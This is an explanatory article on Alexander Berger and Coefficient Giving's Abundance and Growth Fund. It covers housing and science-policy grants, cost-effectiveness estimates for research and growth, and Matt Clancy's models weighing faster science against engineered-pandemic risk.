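# Alexander Berger on funding economic growth, abundance and science alongside AI safety

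## Who Berger is and what the growth fund pays for

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger argues that faster economic growth and better science are among the best things a donor can pay for. He also thinks that advanced AI could do harm worldwide, and that reducing the danger deserves large sums.

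Coefficient Giving acts on both beliefs. Since 2015 it has funded AI safety, the work of making advanced AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. In March 2025 it launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which will spend at least $120 million over three years, mostly in the United States, on removing obstacles to building and inventing. Faster science can also bring dangerous technologies sooner, so it is not obvious that one funder should fund both.

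### Berger and Coefficient Giving

Smith (2026) writes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger joined the organisation more than a decade ago to research global health, and that he had some doubts about his colleagues' interest in AI. The organisation was then GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky (2023) writes in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he and Berger have worked together since 2011, and he counts Berger as a co-founder who first led the giving on policy. They were co-CEOs from 2021 until July 2023, when Karnofsky chose to work only on AI and Berger became sole CEO.

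As co-CEOs, Berger and Karnofsky each led half of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that Berger's half judged grants by how much health or wellbeing they added worldwide. It relied on evidence and track record, and expected recognisable results within about ten years. Karnofsky's half judged grants by how much they raised the chance of a good and very long-lasting future, often with little evidence. Berger's half still left room for long shots such as policy advocacy and scientific research, and the growth fund grew out of that work.

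Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Employees of Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, find and recommend its grants. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz set up a separate organisation so that other donors could use its research too. For years few did, but that has begun to change. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, and that over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures.

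In September 2026 Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and put its total so far at $7 billion. The biggest single change is its commitment to the charities GiveWell recommends, which it raised from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving staff called this a one-off surge from Good Ventures in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). They expect much more money from new donors later, and want charities to be large enough by then to use it. The growth fund is small by comparison. Its $120 million works out at $40 million a year, less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

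Coefficient Giving funds malaria nets, zoning reform, AI safety and chicken welfare. It compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much additional funding would help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Within global health and wellbeing, staff also try to convert different results (a new vaccine, less lead in children's blood, faster growth) into common units. They don't expect that to work for something like the chance of a bioterrorist attack, where they rely more on judgement and ranking.

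This follows from a practice that Coefficient Giving calls worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that would lead a donor to favour one kind of cause over the rest. Since thoughtful people disagree about which set is right, Coefficient Giving backs several at once. Under one, the priority is growth at the technological frontier, meaning the rich countries where most new technology first appears. Under another, it is preventing global catastrophes, and under a third, the health and incomes of the poorest people alive today. Funding one often leaves less money for another, and Berger acknowledges "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds" in his letter for Coefficient Giving.

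### From housing to a growth fund

The growth work began with housing. In the early 2010s, many academics believed that zoning, the local rules on what can be built where, was pushing up the cost of homes in American cities, but almost nobody was organising to change it. Berger, then the program officer for US policy, made small grants to groups such as California YIMBY (for "yes in my backyard") and to the first national conference of the pro-housing movement. He recalls in the Coefficient Giving letter that those few grants made his organisation the movement's biggest funder. From 2015 to March 2025, it made almost $27 million in housing grants.

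Housing counts as growth policy because workers who can't afford to live in highly productive cities stay in less productive places and earn less. Dense cities also seem to be good at producing inventions, so a housing shortage may hold back technology as well as wages.

In 2021 Coefficient Giving began a second line of grants, for innovation policy work that aims to change how governments fund and regulate research. These grants totaled over $20 million by March 2025. Coefficient Giving was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works with both parties. It also funded the Institute for Replication, which repeats published studies to check their results, and a University of Chicago group that designs incentives for companies to develop things like vaccines. The grants respond to complaints that the big public science agencies burden researchers with paperwork,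 take too long over applications, and prefer safe projects to risky ones that might matter more.

Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) describes a fund that combined the two lines and nearly tripled the money committed to them. Good Ventures put in $60 million and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also contributed. The staff saw an opening in American politics, with Democratic governors relaxing rules on homebuilding and Trump's energy secretary wanting fewer rules on nuclear power. But they limited the fund to three years because they had learned from other causes that "political winds can shift rapidly". Three years seemed long enough to see early signs of progress and short enough to change course.

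Part of the money goes to building up two movements, abundance and Progress Studies. The abundance movement wants to increase the supply of housing, energy and other goods by removing rules and procedures that block it. Its best-known text is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Progress Studies, which Collison helped to start, focuses more on what drives scientific, technological and economic progress, and is less tied to particular bills. An essay from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, traces the progress movement to disappointment with slow productivity growth after the 2008 financial crisis. It describes the abundance movement's main targets, housing, energy and transport, as areas where building physical things got harder while software kept advancing.

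Matt Clancy, an economist, ran the fund from the start and became its permanent head in May 2025. He had led the innovation grants, and Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) credits that work with a major part in the decision to launch the fund. Clancy was also a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress. Caleb Watney, who now oversees the fund, came from the same institute in 2026 to run Coefficient Giving's public policy work. Clancy thinks paying for discovery is not enough, because an idea helps nobody until it becomes something people can use, such as a home, a medicine or a supply of power.

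That explains the range of fields. Besides housing and science policy, the team that Coefficient Giving has introduced covers energy, clinical trials and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to hire good people and carry out its decisions. In energy, the team wants faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. It wants clinical trials to be shorter and cheaper without lowering health standards. Dylan Matthews, who was a journalist at Vox for years, leads the work on state capacity. Alex Armlovich, who leads the work on housing, sits on the board that sets rent increases for New York's regulated apartments.

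The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* connects these seemingly unrelated areas by describing permitting processes, drug approval procedures and systems for choosing research proposals as "social technologies", ways for people to organise themselves to get something done. Like machines, they can be more or less productive. A government can copy the best version already in use somewhere, or invent a better one through research and trial. The big difference from machines is that some people want to keep the old version. Residents of a city and people who would like to move there may disagree about whether to build at all, and the fund's staff think this conflict between incumbents and newcomers cuts across the usual party lines.

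The payoff they hope for comes from compounding. Income that grows 1% a year, roughly the pace of much of this century, is about 65% higher after 50 years. At 2%, the pace of most of the last century, it is about 170% higher. No grantmaker will raise national growth by a full percentage point, but a lasting gain of even a tiny fraction of a point would be worth a great deal. Economists estimate that the benefits of research to society are many times its cost.

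### What grantees have won

The clearest results are in housing. Open New York, a grantee, campaigned for City of Yes, a New York City reform that reduced the number of parking spaces builders must provide, allowed small extra homes on existing lots, and made it easier to turn offices into apartments. The reform is the city's largest zoning change since 1961. The city's planning department expects it to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, well short of the hundreds of thousands that policymakers think the city needs.

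California followed in 2025 with SB 79, which allows apartment buildings of up to nine storeys near frequent public transport. California YIMBY co-sponsored the bill and helped build the coalition behind it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), the law could lead to hundreds of thousands more homes. Washington State passed two bills the same year, one on building near transit and one cutting parking requirements. Two more grantees, the Sightline Institute and Futurewise, had worked on them.

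The funder deserves less credit for these housing reforms than its own publicity sometimes implies. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that Open New York had "helped pass" City of Yes. By November, in his essay on the new name, Berger wrote that the funder's grantees had led the charge there and in California, and he described the homes as something the laws "will enable". Legislators, governors, unions, developers and other donors also had a hand in these fights, and nobody can know how they would have gone without the grants. The housing totals are also forecasts, and high interest rates or construction costs could keep many of the permitted homes from being built.

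There is still a good case for partial credit, which may be all Berger needs. If the whole $27 million had gone to winning City of Yes, it would come to about $340 per expected home. If the grants deserve only a tenth of the credit, the figure rises to $3,400, still a tiny fraction of the price of a New York apartment. In fact, the money also paid for campaigns in several other states. The funder's claim to credit is most believable for the early years, when small grants kept advocates working on an issue that hardly anyone else would fund, and least believable for any single law passed a decade later with a large movement behind it.

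These are also mostly victories of the older housing programme. City of Yes passed before the fund existed, and California YIMBY had been a grantee for years before SB 79. Every success Coefficient Giving highlighted for the fund in its review of 2025 was about housing, with nothing yet from energy, clinical trials or state capacity. The best-known result in science policy is a 2023 partnership in which the Institute for Progress helped the National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of research, test new ways of backing risky projects. If the partnership leads to better science, that will take years to show.

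Critics on the left object to the whole programme as a favour to private business. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, in an article on ProMarket, likens the abundance movement's story to that of DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to cut government, and argues that it ignores the harms to third parties that many regulations exist to prevent. If that is right, a developer or energy company keeps the savings from a lighter rule while its neighbours live with the pollution. The staff of the Abundance and Growth Fund answer that policy should ensure that gains are "large and widely shared, and losses are small or compensated". They add that when a rule has bad side effects, it is usually better to find one that does the same job without them. That principle meets the objection, and Washington's transit bill is a decent example of it in practice. A property tax holiday for builders made it possible to require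 affordable homes in the new buildings, which won over advocates who had resisted. But parking requirements are an easy target, and the objection has more force against faster environmental reviews and drug trials, where the rules protect people from real dangers and the fund has less of a record to judge.

### Growth in poorer countries

The Abundance and Growth Fund reaches the world's poor only indirectly, as inventions spread from rich countries, which can take decades. Berger has a separate fund for growth where they live. Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* notes that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and that economists broadly agree growth is central to ending poverty, though they have long argued over which policies produce it. Justin Sandefur, an economist formerly at the Center for Global Development think tank, leads the fund, which began in mid-2025. It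 pays for research, policy advice and businesses with a social mission.

The theory of change differs from the American one. Governments in these countries often lack technical staff and ready money, so Open Philanthropy's *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* asked above all for grantees who combine rigorous economics with experience making policy in their own countries. The Livelihood Impact Fund, another donor, shares the cost. Devex's *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies test new ways to spur economic growth* calls the effort a test of whether private donors can help at all while trade disruption, automation and falling aid budgets make growth harder. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health and Development* (2026) announced the hiring of Amanda Glassman, who has overseen the fund since September 2026. She also oversees grants meant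 to get rich countries to give more aid and spend it better.

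## The calculation behind funding growth and science

The economic case for the growth fund starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Berger and his Coefficient Giving colleague Otis Reid give penicillin and jet engines as examples in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (2025). Only one person can eat a given loaf of bread, but once somebody has worked out how to treat an infection with penicillin, every doctor in the world can use the method.

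The world benefits when anyone can use a discovery, but whoever paid for the research may not recover the money. In *Metascience 101*, a podcast series from the Institute for Progress, the economist Heidi Williams explains that a company that spends millions testing a drug could never earn the money back if rivals were free to copy it. Patents solve part of the problem, but they don't cover many of the basic discoveries that universities make, so markets supply too little research. Governments fund research too, but each has a weaker version of the same problem. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so most of those who could gain from a discovery funded by American taxpayers live elsewhere.

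People then have to put the idea to use, and rules on building, research grants and drug approval slow them down. Williams gives the example of drug patents, which last 20 years and which companies file for before clinical trials begin. A company has 18 years of protection left if its trials take two years, but only two if they take 18. Williams and her colleagues studied cancer drugs and concluded that shorter trials would bring many more treatments for cancers that companies now neglect. So a slow approval process can discourage companies from inventing some drugs at all, as well as delaying others.

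A donor can't do much about this by paying for research directly, because the world already spends about $2 trillion a year on research and development (R&D). But changing a rule can cost little compared with the spending it governs. The two biggest American science agencies together hand out around $60 billion a year. Advocates who got them to spend that money slightly better could do good worth far more than their salaries, and the case for the fund depends on how much more.

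In the launch announcement on the Coefficient Giving website, Berger and Reid cite an estimate by the Stanford economist Chad Jones that new ideas account for around half of the growth in US income per person over the past 50 years. They also cite Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who put the social return on R&D at $14.40 for every $1 spent.

Clancy explained the Jones and Summers method on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If the United States stopped all R&D for one year, it would save that year's research budget. But it would later miss a year's growth, normally about 2%, and then stay about 2% poorer than it otherwise would have been in every year after that. In its simplest form, the method attributes all income growth to research. Chad Jones's estimate would cut the result by about half, still leaving a very good return.

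### Why average research falls short

Even when spending has a high return in dollars, a funder might do more good by giving the money to very poor people instead. Tom Davidson compared these options in a report for Open Philanthropy. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise is worth the same to anyone, rich or poor. Raising one person's income by 10% then does about as much good as raising 1,000 people's incomes by 0.01%.

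Davidson begins with a toy example:

- The world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D, which makes the most advanced economies 1% more productive each year.
- An extra $20 billion is 1% more research, so for one year productivity grows by 1.01% instead of 1%.
- Everyone's income is then 0.01% higher in later years. With 8 billion people and a cut-off at 50 years, that makes 400 billion person-years of a 0.01% raise.
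- Under the logarithmic assumption, this equals a 10% raise for 400 million people for one year.

The same $20 billion could instead be given away as cash. Someone who lives on $500 a year needs $50 for a 10% raise, so $20 billion would pay for 400 million such raises. In this toy example, research and cash for the very poor do equal good.

Davidson then corrects the example for things it leaves out.

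| Correction | Effect on the value of R&D |
|---|---|
| Count benefits after year 50, with a 0.2% yearly discount in case a disaster wipes them out | Raises it |
| Ideas get harder to find | Lowers it |
| World population grows to 11 billion by 2100 | Raises it slightly |
| Some people never benefit from advances in rich countries | × 0.7 |
| R&D deserves only part of the credit for productivity growth | × 0.4 |
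| Extra researchers in the same year partly duplicate each other's work | Lowers it slightly |
| More productive economies also buy more machines | × 1.5 |
| All corrections together | × 0.45 |

The three corrections with exact figures multiply to 0.42, and the others nearly cancel out. The least obvious correction accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In Davidson's model, yearly productivity growth equals a constant × L^0.75 × A^−2.4, where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of productivity. Each time productivity doubles, the next idea takes about five times as much effort. Extra research today uses up some of the easier discoveries that later researchers would have made, so the 0.01% gain in income shrinks towards zero over time, and most of the benefit arrives within a century.

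After the corrections, $20 billion of R&D does as much good as giving 180 million people a 10% raise for one year. That works out to about $110 per raise, and the same $110 would give someone on $500 a year a 22% raise. The funder defines 1X as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000. On that scale, cash for the very poor scores 100X and average R&D scores 45X, far below the 1,000X cost-effectiveness bar for health and wellbeing grants when Davidson wrote.

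Some of the inputs are guesses. Davidson calls the 0.7 arbitrary, and the 0.4 is a judgement about how to share credit between research and things like business innovation. But suppose both were 1, so that research deserved all the credit and everyone on Earth benefited fully. The score would rise only to about 160X. Davidson also tried futures in which productivity growth never fades, and most of these raised the score by no more than seven times, to about 315X. (The exception is research that hastens advanced AI, which he set aside, along with the harm that new technology can do.)

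The economist Eli Dourado raises a different objection in the IFP series, arguing that ideas have become harder to use rather than harder to find. If he is right, laws and local vetoes partly cause the slowdown that Davidson attributes to scarcer discoveries. That would make removing these obstacles more valuable, but it would do little for a donor who only funds laboratories.

Davidson also estimates that R&D in 1800 may have done over 100 times as much good per dollar as it does today. The share of the economy devoted to research was between 36 and 96 times smaller then, and a discovery could lead other people to take up research. This weakens a popular argument in Progress Studies that speeding up innovation should be the world's top priority because past inventions improved life so much.

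### How a grant could do 22 times better

To get from 45X to 1,000X, a grant has to do about 22 times as much good as average research spending. Davidson suggests a funder could do this by picking unusually good projects, such as research on the problems of the global poor. Or it could use leverage, for example by lobbying for more visas for skilled workers, which might add more researchers than the same money could hire.

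Clancy built the innovation policy programme on the second route. He estimates that the average $1 spent on science produces $70 of benefit, counting better health as well as higher incomes. That is more than Davidson's 45X for R&D in general, but still not enough. So Clancy supposes that a donor spends $1 billion a year on making science work better, and that this makes science 10% more effective. By his figures, the world spends roughly $360 billion a year on science, so a 10% improvement would be like spending another $36 billion. At $70 per $1, that produces about $2.5 trillion of benefit a year, over 2,000 times what the donor spent.

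Clancy says openly that he made up the 10%. There is some evidence that the way funders hand out money affects the research they get. Berger and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress discuss a study that compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar ones on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Howard Hughes institute picks people instead of projects and leaves them alone for longer. Its scientists wrote almost twice as many of the most-cited papers, and more papers that hardly anyone cited. That makes a 10% improvement believable for agencies that adopt better methods, but it isn't evidence that a think tank can persuade them to do so.

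The evidence on skilled immigration is more direct. Berger describes research showing that, among people who did equally well in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, those who moved to the United States later produced much more mathematics than those who stayed in poorer countries. Watney adds that they were about twice as productive as those who moved to Britain. Berger partly concedes that people who move may be more ambitious to begin with, but the similar early scores make it unlikely that talent explains the whole gap. He also stresses that the world gains when scientists gather where they do their best work, regardless of which country that is.

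Changing the law is harder. The House of Representatives once passed an exemption from green card limits for people with advanced science degrees, but the final version of the bill left it out. If a campaign has a one in ten chance of success, a win has to be worth ten times as much as a guaranteed one to justify the same grant.

### How the bar has moved

A funder that makes its best grants first stops when the money runs out, and the bar is the value of the last grant it can afford. So the bar depends on the funder's wealth as well as the quality of its options. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that Coefficient Giving raised its bar to about 2,100X in 2023, when its assets had fallen and it had found better things to fund. In December 2025 it lowered the bar slightly, to 2,000X. It wrote that the bar would have dropped further without new opportunities,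 including those in the Abundance and Growth Fund.

In July 2026 the bar went back to about 1,000X. For a health grant this means saving a year of healthy life for every $100, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The main reason was that staff expect extra money in later years. Much of that money depends on the price of very volatile assets, and staff admit it may never arrive. Rapid progress in AI was a lesser reason, since safe and powerful AI could make the world so much richer that it would need less aid later.

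The lower bar helps the growth team a great deal. If average science scores 70X, a science policy grant had to score about 30 times that to pass in 2023 and now has to score about 14 times that. Clancy's hypothetical $1 billion would have had to make science 8% more effective to reach 2,000X, and now 4% is enough. If the whole growth fund, at $40 million a year, went to science policy, it would have to make the world's science about 0.16% more effective each year, which is a modest target but far too small an improvement to measure.

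### What a little more progress is worth

In April 2026, Clancy estimated the value of a brief speed-up in growth in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*. Suppose US income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of 2%, and then returns to 2%. With income at about $90,000 per person, the extra 0.1% is $90 a year. The average American is around 40 and might work for another 25 years, so 340 million people would gain $765 billion in total.

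Clancy adds a gain in health. American life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years each year, and he assumes that medical progress causes most of this. If all progress is 5% faster for a year, people live an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the lowest figure the US health department uses, so the health gain is worth $479 billion. The income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion.

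He acknowledges that the sum leaves out people not yet born, changes in population, and any discount for later benefits, and that it holds the $90 fixed although incomes grow. His fuller model, which follows the effects for 300 years, also gives $1.2 trillion under its default settings. The growth fund's team uses a "similar, but not identical" method to judge grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026).

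Clancy's value for health looks high by the funder's own standards. If $100 per year of healthy life equals 1,000X, then Coefficient Giving values each year at $100,000, about a third of Clancy's figure. Using $100,000 would lower the total to about $0.9 trillion. But Clancy counts only benefits to Americans, and other countries would eventually use many of the same inventions.

Neither change affects his point much, but a cost-effectiveness estimate needs a cost as well as the trillion-dollar benefit, and Clancy doesn't give one for the extra 0.1%. To return $1,000 for every $1, the $120 million fund would have to produce about $120 billion of benefit, a tenth of his total. That would mean raising US growth by about 0.01 percentage points for one year, which is again too little to measure.

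### Public support for science

Most of this leverage works through public money, so it depends on voters and politicians continuing to pay for science. Berger discussed the problem with Watney and the economist Tyler Cowen in the IFP series, before the growth fund existed. He thinks the public likes science well enough and doubts better publicity would achieve much. He is worried that scientists have moved to the left over the past 50 years and that their bipartisan support is decaying. Still, he thinks people underrate how secure the science agencies are. Congress stopped Trump when he tried to cut the NIH budget in his first term.

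Berger also says the agencies are so cautious because curiosity-driven research can look silly from outside (the standard example is a study that put shrimp on a treadmill). Officials protect themselves with long applications and reviews. His staff saw the effect when they invited applications from scientists whom the NIH had turned down for a special "transformative" research grant. Most of the proposals were surprisingly conventional. The NIH had still asked for preliminary results, so applicants had to do much of the research before they could get funding for it.

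Reform therefore has a political downside. Berger points out that an agency that takes more risks will have more embarrassing failures, and opponents will publicise them. He suggests that science policy often does best as a second-tier issue that stays out of the headlines. He now funds efforts to build a public movement around science policy, which fits awkwardly with that view.

Berger is also less hopeful about reform than some of his allies. No other country seems to fund science much better than the United States, and he takes this as a sign that funding bodies either matter less than reformers think or already work about as well as they can. He has a running debate with Patrick Collison, who expects more from reform. Watney replies that only the United States has the money and talent to push science forward on this scale, so the lack of a better example abroad proves little. Berger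 can still fund reform despite his doubts, because a grant can meet the funding bar with a much smaller improvement than the one he doubts.

### Objections from effective altruists

The fund's launch puzzled some effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar. They pointed out that the announcement made growth sound promising, as any charity can do for any cause, without comparing it to anything else. They also asked why a funder that cares about everyone equally would spend the money in one of the world's richest countries.

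The defence of funding growth in rich countries is that ideas spread, and the published models depend entirely on this. If the benefits of research stopped at the American border, Davidson's 45X would fall below 3X. The Abundance and Growth Fund team assumes that technologies eventually reach the whole world, and the history of vaccines and mobile phones supports this assumption. But the spread is slow, and some inventions never spread, such as farming methods that suit only one climate. Some effective altruists had argued for growth over traditional aid for years, but their best example was China, where better policy made hundreds of millions of poor people richer, which supports Berger's other growth fund more than the Abundance and Growth Fund.

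This reply is a weaker defense of funding housing. On an early grant page, Open Philanthropy estimated the value of each new home in coastal California in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of the gains from lower rents and higher wages stay in America, and extra invention is only a small part of the value.

Berger responded to the demand for a comparison soon after the launch. He compared the 70X figure for average science with the bar at the time, and said it was reasonable to doubt whether a grant could close the gap, though he thinks some do. He valued a new home in the most restricted American cities at just over $400,000, so a housing grant met the bar if it caused one extra home to be built for every $200 spent. He added that Good Ventures was raising its own spending in these areas only from about $15 million to $20 million a year, and that the other donors had not offered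 their money for whatever cause he liked best.

By a rough calculation from his figure of $200 per home, the $27 million of housing grants had to add 135,000 homes that nobody would otherwise have built. New York's City of Yes and California's SB 79 might add 280,000 or more between them, so the grants would need about half the credit for both. That is too much to claim when so many others took part in the fights. At the 2026 bar, which allows about $400 per home, a quarter of the credit would be enough, and less if laws in other states count too. The housing work may well meet the bar, but less easily than New York apartment prices would suggest.

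The published models can't establish how much a particular grant changes, and whether the grant passes depends on that estimate. The nearest thing to an outside check came in 2025, when researchers from GiveWell and Coefficient Giving scored samples of each other's grants. They agreed closely on GiveWell's grants. But Coefficient Giving's grants, many of them for policy and research, looked roughly three times as good under its own methods as under GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving staff then gave both sets of judgements equal weight when they compared the two organisations' bars. The sample covered more than growth, and GiveWell may be too sceptical of long shots. But if GiveWell is right, a policy grant that Coefficient Giving scores at 1,500X is worth about 500X, half of what it needs to pass.

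## Whether faster science is still good when it brings new dangers

Davidson's 45X estimate for average research and Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate for a small increase in progress both leave out the harm that new technology can do. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson warned that counting such harms could make the return on some research negative. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading.

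The funder had been thinking about this since 2015, when it still published on GiveWell's blog. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* took its title from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A funder can try to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. For example, laboratories can spot new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, and it would be better for many cities to have this before anyone can cheaply design a virus. The staff still presumed that technology is beneficial by default, and they had little confidence in their ability to predict its effects.

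Deciding what to fund is easiest in a narrow field such as gain-of-function research. The US government lifted a ban on funding it in 2017 and restored the ban in May 2025. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025), Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen say that lifting the ban was plausibly a mistake. But they also quote the physicist Michael Nielsen on quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine and computing as well as to nuclear weapons. Funders of metascience have even less control over which research they speed up, because a better way of awarding grants speeds up whatever scientists were going to study, so they have to ask whether faster science is good overall.

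### What a year without science would cost

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) addresses the question by imagining that all science stops for one year. The only danger he considers is that advances in biology will let terrorists or lone individuals engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He leaves out risks from AI partly because companies drive that field, while most basic biology still happens in universities.

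The pause makes people poorer and shortens their lives. Clancy credits science and technology with income growth of 1% a year and assumes that a pause would remove a quarter of it, leaving everyone's income 0.25% lower in all later years. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with a little over half of that, or about ten weeks. The average person feels these losses only after 74 years, because Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to spread around the world.

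The benefit of a pause arrives much earlier, since a new virus can cross the world in weeks. Clancy supposes that around 2038 the world enters a "time of perils", when the yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic jumps. Stopping science for a year would delay the jump by a year.

He explains the trade-off with a family. A child is born just as the time of perils begins, and later has a child too.

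- Call the extra chance of dying each year *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so one more year of danger costs 2*d* lifetimes.
- Science gives the grandchild 0.25% more income. Clancy counts a year of healthy life as 2 units of wellbeing and the extra income as 0.0025 units, so the grandchild's life is 0.125% better.
- Ten more weeks make a 73-year life 0.261% longer.
- The costs and benefits balance when 2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, which puts *d* at about 0.19%.

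If the danger is smaller than that, the family is better off with the extra year of science. Clancy's full model covers the whole world and allows for slower medical progress over time. It also discounts the future by 2% a year to account for the chance that something like a nuclear war or an AI-driven boom makes past trends a useless guide. The break-even danger in this model is 0.13%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, including superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, made and debated forecasts about threats to humanity. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting short-term events. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%. Clancy converted these forecasts into yearly death rates by guessing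 how many people each pandemic would kill. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021% a year, equivalent to an extra covid-sized pandemic every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or one about every two and a half years.

Both figures are well below 0.13%. In the revised version of May 2024, science scores 69X if there is no time of perils, 68X using the superforecasters' numbers and 48X using the experts'. So the danger could remove almost a third of the value of science. To remove all of it, engineered pandemics would have to kill at least as many people every year as covid did in 2021.

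A simpler model in the same report puts the return on science at 331X instead of 69X, mainly because it lets the population keep growing. Its break-even danger is still 0.15%, so that figure depends much less on the choice of model than the return does. If the time of perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the simpler model's return would fall by only about 5% on the experts' numbers.

### When extinction enters the calculation

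These results include the deaths a pandemic causes but not its effect on humanity's long-term future. If a virus killed everyone, or enough people to end advanced civilisation, the loss would include all the good lives that might have come afterwards.

Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the present wellbeing of everyone on Earth, or 8 days after subtracting the deaths that the experts expect. The experts' forecasts also imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction in each year of the time of perils. At that risk, a year of science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 95 years of wellbeing at today's level. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of only 1 in 625,000, which raises that threshold to about 19,000 years.

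| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of science, leaving out extinction | 68X | 48X |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

Most people would say that humanity has more than 95 good years ahead, so on the experts' forecasts faster science looks like a mistake. The superforecasters' figure of 19,000 years is harder to judge. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's guess that about 10 billion people will go on living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Even a tiny chance that people settle the galaxy would raise the future's value far above 19,000 years, while discounting lowers it. At the discount rate of 0.2% a year that Davidson used, Clancy's formula gives the future a value of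 about 1,750 years, which makes faster science good if the superforecasters are right but bad if the experts are.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He notes that the tournament participants who best predicted others' forecasts, a sign that they understood the opposing arguments, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The third of forecasters most worried about AI also rated natural disasters such as asteroid strikes 14 times as likely as the least worried third did, which looks like general pessimism. When futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022, their middle estimates added up to nearly three attacks, but apparently only one occurred. This evidence is thin, as Clancy admits of the attack forecasts, and none of it bears directly on viruses that nobody can make yet.

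If the experts are right, he sees even odds that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries and a pause would come too late. He also sees even odds that faster science would reduce the danger by finding defences sooner. (Science can change direction quickly. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers were related to covid.) That leaves a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

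Even a 6% chance can outweigh the benefits of faster science if the loss is big enough. Clancy declines to calculate the expected loss because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. Six per cent of a 1 in 4,375 risk is about 1 in 70,000, and at that level faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years. But by his reasoning, faster science is equally likely to help prevent extinction. He doesn't estimate how much it would help, and the benefit could cancel the loss.

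### The 20% rule

Clancy concludes that a funder considering a science reform can usually set aside its effect on catastrophic biological risk, and should fund risk reduction separately. Berger and Oehlsen are more cautious. They agree that the benefits of science far outweigh the forecast harms if one ignores tail risks (unlikely but extreme outcomes), but they see no principled reason to ignore those risks.

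Berger and Oehlsen also report that their biosecurity team thinks Clancy's forecasts "badly underestimate the risks in coming decades". They find this unusually plausible, given the team's expertise and evidence that has become public since the tournament. They don't give the team's own numbers, which would matter a lot. Even without extinction, deaths alone would cancel the benefits of science if the true risk were about three and a half times the experts' forecast, or over 60 times the superforecasters' forecast.

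Their answer is to spend about 20% of the metascience money on work that also helps biosecurity. They believe this is enough to make the whole metascience portfolio reduce biological risk on balance. Reducing risk on balance is a stricter test than Clancy's, because the health and income gains from faster science don't count towards passing it. The 20% has to help biosecurity, but it doesn't have to go to the best biosecurity work available.

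The figure rests on the staff's judgement. Coefficient Giving has not published a calculation behind it, an estimate of the danger that the other 80% adds, or a list of the grants that count towards it. Metascience shares the $120 million growth fund with housing, energy and other work, so 20% of metascience spending must come to well under $24 million over three years.

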